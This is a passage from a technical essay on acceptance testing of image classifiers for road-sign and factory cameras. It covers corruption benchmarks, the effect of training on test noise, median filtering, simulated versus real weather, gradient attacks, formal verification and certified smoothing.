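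Plain sampling is enough for a pass mark of 95 or even 99.9 per cent over a whole domain. Even with splitting, the tester would need thousands of independent photographs, because a certificate for one photograph gives little information about another. Splitting is more useful as an additional check on a few critical scenes that a whole fleet will encounter every day.

### A one-page test protocol

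*Picture the Epsilon* (2026), a study of privacy guarantees for images, makes every choice on development data and then evaluates each fixed classifier once on unused samples. An acceptance test should follow the same pattern.

Before the test, the buyer and the tester sign a plan that fixes:

- the exact version of the product, including its hardware, resizing and compression;
- the domain, and what counts as one independent trial, such as one approach to one sign;
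- each corruption, with its software version, settings and measured strength, and the place in the camera chain where it enters;
- the pass mark for each cell, its justification and any allowed margin;
- the confidence level, the number of trials and the largest permitted number of errors;
- the chance that a classifier of the expected quality will pass the whole plan;
- how to count crashes, missing answers and photographs whose correct label is in dispute;
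- what happens after a failure, including how many new attempts the supplier gets.

The supplier may know the corruptions, their strengths and the pass marks, since these are requirements. The tester keeps the following from the developers:

- the test photographs, the places where they were taken and any others from the same drives;
- the random seeds and the simulated defect maps;
- the results for individual photographs, for as long as the tester may want to use those photographs again.

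A repaired classifier is retested on new photographs. Even so, a classifier exactly at the limit has a 14 per cent chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts, so the plan should either limit the number of attempts or require more confidence at each one.

The test report contains:

- the numbers of photographs, signs and drives, and how the tester selected them;
- for every cell, the number of trials and errors, the measured accuracy and its confidence limit;
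- clean accuracy and the performance drop, calculated from the same photographs;
- for sequences, the share in which every frame was wrong;
- every exclusion, repeated run and departure from the plan, with the reason;
- the decision for each cell and for the product, including the failed cells.

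## Whether a pass carries over to other corruptions and real cameras

A pass shows that a classifier makes few errors on the corruptions in the test plan. Buyers usually hope it will also handle kinds of fault that the test left out, and real faults as well as simulated ones. That depends partly on how the supplier achieved the pass, because a supplier who knows that the test uses impulse noise can prepare for impulse noise alone.

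### Training on the test noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of one network from scratch, each on a different kind of degraded image. The networks sorted pictures into 16 categories, so guessing would get about 6 per cent right. Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits, look much alike to people. But a network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other.

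Training on more kinds of degradation did not solve the problem. Two further networks were trained on every degradation in the experiment except one kind of noise. They became accurate on the degradations used in training but scored only 11 to 14 per cent on the omitted noise, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70 per cent.

The tests were severe, with salt-and-pepper noise covering up to 95 per cent of the pixels and uniform noise added to grey, low-contrast images. The results are therefore weak evidence about mild noise in colour photographs, but they show that a network can learn to handle one kind of noise well without learning almost anything that helps with another.

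Two years later, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reported a more hopeful result. Training with carefully tuned Gaussian and speckle noise improved a ResNet-50's accuracy on corruptions it had not seen in training, and the model easily matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C. But three of the benchmark's 15 corruptions are types of noise, so average accuracy can rise even if accuracy on the other 12 barely improves.

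Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, report results with and without the noise corruptions, which makes it possible to check this. They trained networks on random noise of different shapes, which they describe by the *p*-norm, a measure of the distance between an image *x* and its altered version *x′*:

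$$\|x-x'\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |x_i-x'_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 2, this is ordinary distance. As *p* grows, the largest single change counts for more, and at infinity only that change counts. With *p* = 0, the measure is the number of values that have changed. The random noise for *p* = 0 is impulse noise, which sets a share of the colour values to 0 or 1.

Two images can be equally far from the original and look different. A CIFAR photograph has 3,072 colour values. Changing 31 of them by half the full range moves the image the same Euclidean distance as changing all 3,072 by about 13 steps out of 255. The first change adds a few bright or dark specks, and the second adds a faint grain all over.

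The table shows error rates for one network design on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The noise figures are calculated from two averages that Siedel and colleagues publish, one over 19 corruptions and one over the 15 that are not noise.

| Training | Clean images | Four noise corruptions | Fifteen other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.2% | 70.6% | 46.2% |
| Impulse noise, up to 1% of values | 24.1% | 53.2% | 45.8% |
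| Mixture of three kinds of noise | 26.0% | 30.2% | 41.8% |
| TrivialAugment | 20.0% | 55.1% | 33.3% |
| TrivialAugment and the mixture | 22.4% | 27.5% | 37.4% |

Training on impulse noise cut the error rate by 17 percentage points under noise but by less than half a point under other corruptions. Averaged over three network designs, similar training on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, brought no improvement on corruptions other than noise. Training on any other kind of noise helped with most of the remaining kinds, but only training on impulse noise helped much against impulse noise.

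The last two rows of the table show how an average can mislead a buyer. Adding the noise mixture to TrivialAugment, a training method that makes random edits to the pictures, lowered the average error over all 19 corruptions from 37.9 to 35.3 per cent. But the network got worse on clean images and, on average, on the 15 corruptions that are not noise. A supplier could honestly call this classifier more robust, although it would misread more signs in good weather and probably in fog.

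### Corruptions the developers did not prepare for

Testing on corruptions unlike the familiar ones can expose narrow preparation. In 2021, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, for this purpose. According to Wang and colleagues, it contains the ten corruptions that look least like those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards and patterns of concentric waves. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) summarises Mintun and colleagues' study as finding that training methods meant to improve robustness in general worked well only because their image edits resembled the ImageNet-C corruptions.

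A recent method shows the same gap on a smaller scale. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, compare a network's internal responses to clean and corrupted images during training, keep the parts that respond most consistently, and add altered copies of them. They tested this on several network designs and training methods. In the ten cases with results on both benchmarks, the corruption error on ImageNet-C fell every time, by 3.7 points on average. On ImageNet-C-bar it fell by only 0.9 points on average and rose slightly in four cases. With AugMix, a widely used training method, the error fell from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but rose from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar.

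A buyer who had only the ImageNet-C figures would overestimate this improvement about fourfold. The gains on the benchmark's corruptions were real, so a buyer whose camera produces exactly those corruptions would benefit.

### A median filter in front of the classifier

A supplier can also pass without changing the classifier, by cleaning up the image first. A median filter replaces each value with the middle one of the nine values in the surrounding 3 by 3 square. In an evenly coloured area, a pixel comes out black only if at least five of those nine values are black. With 5 per cent salt-and-pepper noise, half of it black, the chance of that is

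$$\sum_{i=5}^{9}\binom{9}{i}\,0.025^i\,0.975^{9-i}\approx 0.0000011$$

and the chance for white is the same. The noisy stop-sign photograph has about 2,500 specks. If all of it were evenly coloured, the filter would leave roughly one speck in every nine such photographs. Even at 27 per cent noise, the highest ImageNet-C level, only 0.7 per cent of the values would still be black or white.

The classifier would therefore score almost as well on filtered images with impulse noise as on filtered clean images. Its score in fog would hardly change, and the filter cannot sharpen a blurred image.

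The filter is much less effective against real hot pixels than against the simulated specks. After colour estimation, the defective red site in the earlier example became a patch with 240 in the centre, 170 at the four direct neighbours and 135 at the corners, on a background of 100. The middle of those nine values is 170, so the filter lowers the centre only to 170. The direct neighbours drop to 135, and only the corners return to 100. This leaves a small coloured cross with more than a third of the original total error.

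The filter also removes fine detail. A straight line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in the square, so the filter deletes it. If the strokes of the digits on a speed-limit sign are a twelfth as wide as the sign, they are one pixel wide when the sign is 12 pixels across in the image. The filter may then turn a "50" into an empty circle, and a classifier that could have read the sign at that distance without the filter would be able to read it only when the car is closer.

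This loss can go unnoticed if the acceptance criterion limits only the performance drop. Suppose a classifier is 97 per cent accurate on clean images and 91 per cent accurate on noisy ones, and the filter makes it 95 per cent accurate on both. The drop disappears, but if noise affects one approach in a thousand, the overall error rate rises from 3.0 to 5.0 per cent, because nearly all the images the car encounters are clean.

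Such a filter is legitimate if the supplier ships it with the product, and it may be the right choice for a monochrome factory camera with isolated bad pixels and large objects to recognise. But the tester should find out whether the pass depends on the specks being isolated. One way, which needs no access to the product's internals, is to replace the same number of pixels in 3-by-3 blocks. In an even area, the filter leaves five of the nine pixels in each block corrupted. If accuracy collapses with the blocks but not with the single specks, the pass is probably weak evidence of robustness to larger defects. A separate result for small, distant signs on clean images would show the effect of the lost detail.

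### Are the old corruptions still new?

When Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019, most networks were trained on ImageNet, whose fairly clean photographs contain little blur or noise. Many large vision models are now trained on billions of web images, many of them blurred, grainy or heavily compressed. A good score may therefore show that a model can handle corruptions that were absent from its training data, or only that it was trained on similar ones.

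Li and colleagues give three pieces of evidence that large models have already seen corruptions like those in ImageNet-C during training. First, they searched LAION, a huge public collection of web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar pictures. Second, they used a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, based on the features a network extracts from them. ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, while their new benchmark, LAION-C, was about 70. Third, large models kept most of their accuracy on ImageNet-C as the severity rose, but lost much more on LAION-C.

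These results do not isolate the effect of training on degraded images. LAION-C may just be harder, since its corruption strengths were chosen so that accuracy would fall to the level of guessing. A cleaner experiment would train the same model with and without the degraded web images. Wang and colleagues also found that robustness does not necessarily grow with the size of the model or its training data, so a buyer cannot infer robustness from a supplier's statement that the model was trained on billions of images.

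LAION-C applies six artificial distortions to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories. The distortions include rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, redrawing it in short vertical lines, and covering it with stickers. A ResNet-50 with 81 per cent accuracy on ordinary ImageNet scored 20 per cent on LAION-C, while a large model called EVA, with 90 per cent on ImageNet, scored 67.5 per cent. The best of 19 human participants reached 55 per cent.

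The two benchmarks also rank models differently. Across 40 models that scored at least 60 per cent on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.66. If there are no ties, 17 per cent of model pairs are in opposite order in the two rankings, or about 130 of 780 pairs.

Developers can train a model on new distortions, which then no longer test how it handles unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues trained a large model on more than 336,000 distorted images. Its accuracy rose from 45 to 81 per cent on mosaics and from 51 to 94 per cent on vertical lines, but barely changed on clean images. They wanted to prove that the distorted images still contained enough information to recognise the objects, and they ask others not to train on the benchmark.

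They also suspect that some models succeed by using the background. At the highest level, the stickers cover about 92 per cent of the object, yet some models still identify it. A traffic-sign classifier could also rely on the background if most of the stop signs in the test photographs stood at the same kind of junction. It would then pass with the sign almost invisible, and might report a stop sign at a junction that has none. Including photographs of similar junctions without stop signs would expose this problem.

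It is fine for a classifier to have trained on the corruptions in its acceptance test. A car that will drive in fog, for example, should have a classifier trained on fog. But good results on familiar corruptions are evidence about those corruptions, so a buyer who wants evidence about unforeseen faults needs to test with corruptions the supplier has not prepared for.

### Simulated and real bad weather

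*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares how semantic segmentation networks perform under synthetic and real corruptions. These networks assign a category such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. All of them were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 cities in ordinary weather. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of real driving scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones.

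They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the points for all networks lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The 95 per cent intervals in the table treat the 26 Cityscapes-trained networks listed in the paper as independent. Many of them are closely related, so the intervals are too narrow.

| Simulated | Real | Correlation | Approximate interval |
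|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | All ACDC scenes | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Simulated snow predicts performance in real snow well, even though the two look quite different to a person. Simulated fog is a poor predictor of performance in real fog. Simulated frost seems to predict it better, though with so few networks that could be chance. The brightness corruption predicts performance at night only weakly, as expected, because it makes pictures lighter. A realistic appearance or a matching name is therefore a poor guide to whether a simulation predicts performance in real conditions.

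The same comparison appears in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark of 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. Its conclusion that researchers need not "go into the wild" to photograph such conditions is too strong for acceptance testing. Agnihotri and colleagues themselves limit their conclusion to "relative analysis", meaning comparisons between models. The larger benchmark also tests its object detectors only on simulated corruptions, so it does not make the comparison for them.

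ACDC contains bad weather and darkness but was not designed to include broken cameras. Impulse noise makes up only one fifteenth of the simulated average used in the comparison. The correlation of 0.76 is therefore not evidence that performance under impulse noise predicts performance with a failing sensor.

Part of the correlation may also come from general quality, since a better network tends to do better on every kind of image. The simulated score should therefore be judged by whether it predicts the real one better than clean accuracy does. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a large 2020 study of ImageNet models, accounted for general quality by measuring how far each model's accuracy on changed images exceeded what its clean accuracy would predict. Across 204 models and 213 test conditions, it often found little or no transfer of robustness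 from simulated to natural changes. The natural changes were mostly newly collected photographs and video frames, so this result doesn't show whether robustness transfers to faulty cameras either.

### Predicting a ranking and predicting an error rate

Even a perfect correlation between error rates in simulation and in real use does not show how often one product will fail in real use. Suppose five sign readers misread 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 per cent of signs with simulated dirt on the lens and, in the same order, 14, 18, 22, 26 and 30 per cent with real dirt. The correlation is 1, and the simulation ranks the five correctly. But the second-best reader, which passes a limit of 10 per cent in the simulation, misreads 18 per cent of signs with real dirt.

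A tester could correct for this by fitting a line through the results of many classifiers and reading off the expected real score of a new one. The scatter around the line limits how precise this can be. With a correlation *r*, the typical prediction error, as a fraction of the overall spread of real scores, is

$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

For *r* = 0.76, the standard deviation of the prediction error is 0.65 times that of the real scores. If real scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across networks, a prediction from the simulated score would have a 95 per cent range of about ±13 points. The range is about ±10 points for snow and more than ±18 for fog, which is hardly better than guessing the average. These ranges may be too narrow, because they assume that the fitted line is known exactly and that the new classifier resembles those used to fit it.

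That is good enough to shortlist suppliers, because later tests can still reveal a wrong choice, but it is far too imprecise to show that a classifier meets a 90 per cent pass mark.

### Evidence that would justify relying on a simulation

A synthetic result would be much more informative if the test also included corruptions unknown to the supplier and real degraded images that match the simulated ones.

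The tester can keep the exact corruptions secret and still let the supplier know the requirements. The test plan can list the camera faults that the classifier must tolerate, and state that the tester will simulate each one in several undisclosed ways. For defective pixels, the tester might use bright specks only, impulses with random values, small coloured patches, and a dead line. The plan should also set the pass mark for these variants in advance. A classifier that does well on ordinary impulse noise but badly on the variants has probably learned to handle only one noise generator. Once the supplier has received detailed results for a variant, the tester needs a new one. The variants should be based on a list of the camera's failures, unlike the mosaics and stickers in LAION-C.

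Matched real images answer a different question, namely how far the simulated error rate is from the real one. The tester needs the same scenes in three versions:

1. Photograph each sign with a clean, healthy camera.
2. Photograph it again from the same place, in the same light, with the real fault, such as a dirty lens or a sensor from an old vehicle.
3. Add the simulated fault to the first photograph, at a strength measured from the second.

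Researchers have made controlled real images of this general kind, such as the ImageNet-ES dataset, which consists of photographs taken with varied camera settings. For a particular product, the images should come from its own camera.

Suppose the tester does this for 1,000 signs at different places. The classifier misreads 60 signs with simulated dirt and 80 with real dirt, including 30 that it misreads in both cases. That leaves 50 signs misread only with real dirt and 30 only with simulated dirt. The real error rate is 2 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.9 points, so the upper 95 per cent limit on the difference is about 3.5 points. If the buyer tolerates 10 per cent errors with real dirt, the limit in the simulated test should be 6.5 per cent, or lower to allow for sampling error in that test.

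A simulation may also be a poor guide to which individual signs a classifier will misread. In the example, the classifier misread 80 signs through real dirt, but only 30 of those same signs in the simulation. An engineer who used the simulated errors to decide which signs need attention would miss the other 50.

If 1,000 real photographs are enough to test the pass mark directly, the tester should use them and skip the correction. The simulation is more useful for corruption strengths, lighting conditions and places that the real photographs do not cover. It is safest at strengths between those the tester has checked against real images, and riskier outside that range. For faults too rare to photograph, such as memory errors, the tester can trigger the fault in the camera or its data link and record the output.

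The measured difference applies to one classifier, one camera and one kind of fault, and it can grow when the supplier retrains the classifier. If the supplier adds simulated dirt to the training images, errors on simulated images might fall from 60 to 20 while errors on real images fall only from 80 to 75. The old allowance of 3.5 points would then be too small, so after every such update the tester has to take new real images, or at least rerun the test on the existing ones.

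## What gradient-based attacks and formal proofs add

A classifier can pass a corruption test and still misclassify images that differ from the clean photograph far less than the noisy test images do, because random noise rarely produces such images. Gradient-based attacks can find them, and formal proofs can sometimes rule them out. Both methods usually require the network's weights, so a buyer without access to the weights has to ask the supplier to run the analysis or give the network to a laboratory.

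### How a gradient finds an error

A common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Suppose the tester may change each of the 150,528 colour values in the stop-sign photograph by up to 2 steps out of 255:

1. Calculate the gap between the highest score of any wrong label and the score for "stop sign", as in multilevel splitting.
2. Calculate the gradient of this gap for all the colour values.
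3. Move every value slightly in the direction that increases the gap, and bring back any value that has passed the limit.
4. Repeat, for example 100 times. If the label is still right, start again from a different random point within the limit.

The attack works because tiny effects add up. If moving one colour value in its harmful direction raises the gap by 0.0001, moving every value in its harmful direction raises it by 15. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their total effect is typically about 0.04.

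A gradient-based attack can show that an error exists, but not how often a camera will produce it. Suppose one noise pattern in a trillion makes the classifier misread this sign. At 30 frames a second, with new noise in every frame, one camera would take about a thousand years to record a trillion frames, while a million cars with one camera each would together take about nine hours. The attack's result would be the same if the error were a million times as common. Multilevel splitting can estimate the probability without gradients, and in 2023 Tit, Furon and Rousset proposed a method that uses gradients to guide the estimate.

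A failed gradient-based attack proves little about robustness, because the search for an adversarial input can get stuck even when one exists. Some published defences made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the errors. Ford and colleagues tested several of these defences under Gaussian noise and found no improvement (*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*). A noise test, which takes little computation, can therefore expose a defence that only appears to work.

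### From an error rate to a distance

For Gaussian noise, there is a simple link between the error rate and the distance to the nearest error. It is exact if the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat:

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here *d* is the distance from the clean image to the boundary, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), μ is the error rate, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The classifier errs when the component of the noise pointing straight at the boundary exceeds *d*. This component is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has.

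One per cent of normally distributed numbers lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so with noise of standard deviation 0.1 per colour value and an error rate of 1 per cent, the boundary is 0.23 from the original image. The noise vector for all 150,528 colour values has a length of about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39, so the nearest error is roughly 170 times closer than a typical noisy image. Spread evenly over the photograph, a change of length 0.23 would alter each colour value by only 0.15 of a step out of 255.

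The distance to the boundary only doubles, to 0.48, when the error rate under noise falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million.

Ford and colleagues found that many real networks behave as if their boundaries were flat, even though those boundaries are not. For each test image, they found the noise strength that gave a 1 per cent error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most distances were close to the formula's prediction.

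The formula can still be badly wrong for a single image. In one case, a network labelled a panda "miniature poodle" in 0.1 per cent of copies with Gaussian noise added. The formula predicted that the nearest error with that label would be 0.246 away, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

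The formula does not work for impulse noise, which makes a few large changes instead of many small ones. Suppose a classifier errs whenever one mid-grey colour value rises by more than *d*. Impulse noise at 5 per cent turns that value white 2.5 per cent of the time, raising it by 0.5. The error rate is therefore 2.5 per cent whether *d* is 0.01 or 0.49, so nobody can calculate the distance *d* from the error rate.

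Even for uniform noise, *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) derives only an inequality for a simple two-class model with a flat boundary. If noise of up to 0.1 per value causes a 1 per cent error rate, the boundary is at most 0.30 away, but it could be much closer.

### What a formal proof covers

A formal verifier tries to prove that no change within a stated set alters the label of one photograph. It calculates the range that each number inside the network can take. If a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for every label's score. If the photograph is labelled "stop sign", the proof is complete when the lowest possible score for that label is above the highest possible score for any other.

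Often the ranges are too wide for the verifier to reach a decision, partly because they are calculated without accounting for the same pixels influencing many neurons. The verifier then splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so many attempts run out of time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the networks and image changes in formal proofs can now be. The largest image classifier in the competition had 138 million weights and took images of 224 by 224 pixels. The best tool proved all 18 cases for this classifier, although some cases allowed only one pixel to change.

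The tools did much worse on road signs. None of them proved any of the 45 cases, and the best one found errors in 36. Each case allowed every colour value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps, with a time limit of eight minutes. The three sign classifiers had between 0.9 and 1.8 million weights, nearly all restricted to +1 or −1, and took pictures 30 to 64 pixels wide.

Developers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier, but this makes it less accurate. An ordinary network classifies about 95 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. One network trained for easier proofs under changes of up to 2 steps classified 83.5 per cent correctly, and a verifier proved that 66.0 per cent of the images would stay correctly classified under such changes. For a network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. For a wider version of the 2-step network,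 1,433 of 10,000 attempted proofs reached a 1,000-second limit without an answer, after more than 16 days of computing in total.

The verifier can also be wrong. In the competition's main track, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or left out the misread image needed to support it. Ladner and colleagues also note that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round, so rounding can change the result for a case very close to the boundary. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in another group's certifier. An attacker who chose a network's initial weights could make the certifier pass images that were not robust, even after the network was trained further. A buyer should therefore be wary of a certificate from the supplier's own tool, and should ask whether it covers the network as shipped, including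 any rounding of its weights.

It is impossible to prove that a classifier stays correct under every possible pattern of impulse noise, because the claim is false. When the noise affects 5 per cent of pixels, those pixels are enough to black out a sign 50 pixels wide and 50 high. Random noise would almost never do this, but the proof would have to cover it.

Limiting the size of a change to an image does not ensure that the image still shows the same thing. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) presents a picture of a rose hip altered in four ways, each changing pixel values by at most 240 out of 255. The picture still shows a rose hip after noise, motion blur or stronger colours are applied, but the fourth change turns it into something else. A useful proof therefore needs a description of what the camera or the weather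 can do to the image.

### Proofs for haze, blur and camera movement

DeepCert, the tool in the British stop-sign example, combines testing with proof. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model uniform haze with a single setting ε:

$$x'=(1-\varepsilon)x+\varepsilon C$$

The haze has colour *C* and strength ε, which runs from 0, where the image is unchanged, to 1, where the whole image is colour *C*. In testing, DeepCert repeatedly halves the range of settings to find where the label first goes wrong. It can test haze, contrast and blur this way, but Paterson and colleagues ran proofs only for haze, on two small speed-sign networks and two small CIFAR-10 networks. All the images were 32 by 32 pixels, and each case study used 30.

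For the speed signs, testing and proof gave the same limit on all 30 images. For one CIFAR-10 image, the lowest haze at which testing found an error was 0.365, but the verifier found one at 0.072. The network classified the image correctly again at 0.18 and failed again at 0.365, and the halving search used in testing had missed the lower range of errors.

A sweep in steps of 0.05 would have found this error too, since the label was also wrong at 0.10 and 0.15. When a corruption has only one setting, a tester can try hundreds of values with little effort, and a proof adds only coverage of the narrow gaps between them. Proofs add more when thousands of values can change independently, but they are also hardest to produce in that case.

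*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) certifies larger networks by changing the classifier. The new "smoothed" classifier makes many randomly altered copies of each photograph, for example at different brightnesses, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most likely label. Suppose the brightness shifts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the network labels 99 per cent of the copies "stop sign". The smoothed classifier's label then cannot change for any brightness shift smaller than 0.2 × 2.33, or 0.47. This is the flat-boundary calculation again, but here it gives a guarantee for a boundary of any shape, because a flat one is the worst case.

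The table gives results for 500 ImageNet photographs. "Certified" is the share that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee for the whole range of the transformation. The last two columns give accuracy under the strongest attacks tried.

| Transformation | Certified | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
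| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Change of size, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

Smoothing and its associated training help greatly with brightness changes and blur. The ordinary network did better under changes of size, so there a buyer who chose smoothing would get a guarantee but a less accurate classifier.

Each certificate is based on random samples and has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. Certifying against brightness and blur takes 100,000 altered copies of each photograph. Certifying one ImageNet photograph usually took between 200 and 2,000 seconds. The guarantee applies only if the product itself uses smoothing, so a car using 1,000 copies per frame at 30 frames a second would have to classify 30,000 images every second. Li, Weber and colleagues do not certify against impulse noise.

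Verifiers can now also handle camera movement, at least for flat objects such as road signs. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) calculate limits on how much each pixel can change as the camera turns or shifts, and pass these limits to a verifier. They could not certify any of 100 traffic-sign images for rotations of up to 5 degrees or shifts of up to a metre. Many of these attempts ran out of time, which does not show that the classifier errs. For a network that indicates to pilots whether the runway is visible, they proved that the answer would stay the same for 16 per cent of images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1 per cent when it turned by up to 1 degree. The network's developers had not trained it for robustness.

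### Do nearby errors matter if nobody is attacking?

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case definitions of robustness are too strong because real inputs do not come from an adversary. They require only that the label stay the same with a probability above a chosen level. Zhang (2022), in *PRoA*, calls worst-case proofs potentially "unduly pessimistic" and instead bounds the chance of failure under specified transformations, using only the classifier's outputs. Webb and colleagues add that when a property can fail, a verifier shows only that it does not hold, while the probability of failure shows how serious the problem is.

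Ford and colleagues disagree. They argue that errors under noise and errors on inputs close to the original image are two signs of the same weakness, so a classifier that fails under random corruption cannot be secure against an attacker either. Mangal also co-wrote *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), which defends proofs of robustness to small changes as a way to end the contest between attackers and defenders. This is compatible with Mangal's earlier paper, which is about ordinary inputs rather than attackers.

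Ordinary test errors and adversarial errors are probably not the same kind of error. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors tended to lie near that boundary, on images that people also found difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes, but 90 per cent of them disappeared when the attack was restricted to images that the task could naturally produce.

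In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) train networks to withstand most changes to an input rather than all of them.

The argument for average-case tests is stronger when faults are accidental. A tolerable hazard rate can only be compared with a probability, and the distance to the nearest error can mislead. In the DeepCert study, two networks tolerated equally small changes to one speed sign, but one withstood twice as much haze. Ford and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples lowered a network's accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent.

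An average score reflects only the noise assumed in the test, so it makes sense to search for the worst case among faults the camera can have. This search may not require a gradient, because an image of 224 by 224 pixels has only 448 rows and columns that could be dead, and a tester can try each one. If someone might tamper with the signs or the camera, the product needs a separate security assessment.

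| Method | Access needed | What a result can show | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random corruption test | Predicted labels | The error rate under the chosen noise | Very rare errors, and faults unlike the noise |
| Search over one setting, as in DeepCert's tests | Predicted labels | A strength at which the label is wrong | Errors between the tested settings |
| Gradient-based attack | Weights | An error exists within the limit | How often it occurs; a failed search proves little |
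| Probability estimate guided by gradients | Weights | How likely the chosen noise is to cause an error on one photograph | Isolated errors, and other photographs |
| Formal verification | Weights | No change in the stated set alters the label of one photograph | Changes outside the set, rounding and software bugs |
| Certified smoothing | Outputs of the original network | With high confidence, the smoothed label holds over a range of one transformation | Other transformations, and products without smoothing |

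## Applying the test in factories

Factories use image classifiers for two jobs that need different acceptance criteria. A protective camera monitors the area around a machine and stops the machine when a person comes too close. If it misses someone, that person can lose a hand. An inspection camera rejects defective finished parts. If it misses a crack, the factory ships a bad part, which is much more serious for a brake disc than for a tin lid.

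The Machinery Regulation normally does not require an outside assessor for an inspection camera, even if a crack the camera misses could later cause a fatal accident. The factory or its customer then has to set the acceptance criterion alone.

### What degrades the picture

A factory camera usually has an easier task than a camera in a car. It sees the same scene every day from a short distance, and the system's builder chooses the lamps. But the air may be full of dust or oil, machines shake the camera mount, and lamps grow dim. *Trimming the Risk*, a study of inspection systems, also mentions unexpected changes in light. The table lists the corruptions that seem to follow from these conditions.

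| Condition | Effect on the image | Corruption to test |
|---|---|---|
| Dust or oil on the lens cover | Soft or dark patches | Overlays made from photographs of dirty covers |
| Oil mist in the air | Low contrast | Haze |
| Vibration | Blur in one direction, small shifts | Motion blur, shifts of a few pixels |
| Ageing lamp | Darker image, changed colours | Lower brightness with added sensor noise |
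| Reflections, welding flashes | Overexposed areas | Bright patches |
| Electrical interference | Damaged rows, lost or repeated frames | Faults injected on the data link |

Some of these corruptions can occur together. If a lamp dims and the camera compensates with a longer exposure, moving parts also blur. *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for inspection assistants, includes motion blur and low light because both occur on assembly lines, but it blurs half of the images and darkens the other half, so no image has both.

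Real images of contamination are easier to get in a factory than on the road, because the tester can dirty the lens cover and photograph the same parts again with everything else unchanged. *Influence of Water Droplet Contamination for Transparency Segmentation* (2024) used 489 real images of transparent objects with three degrees of contamination and found that the degrees are distinguishable. A station could measure contamination this way and signal when cleaning is needed.

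### Where impulse noise fits

As on the road, the most plausible form of impulse noise is a few hot pixels. They can do more harm in a factory because each part appears in the same position, so a hot pixel can hide the same spot on every part until someone replaces the camera.

Salt-and-pepper noise is a poor test for small defects because it can look just like them. Suppose a pinhole shows up as two neighbouring black pixels in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. At 5 per cent noise, half of it black, any given pair of neighbours has a 0.025² chance of turning black, and there are about 100,000 such pairs. The noise therefore creates about 62 false pinholes per image. No person could pick out the real one, so the test would be unfair. A supplier who passed the test by adding a median filter would also erase the real pinholes.

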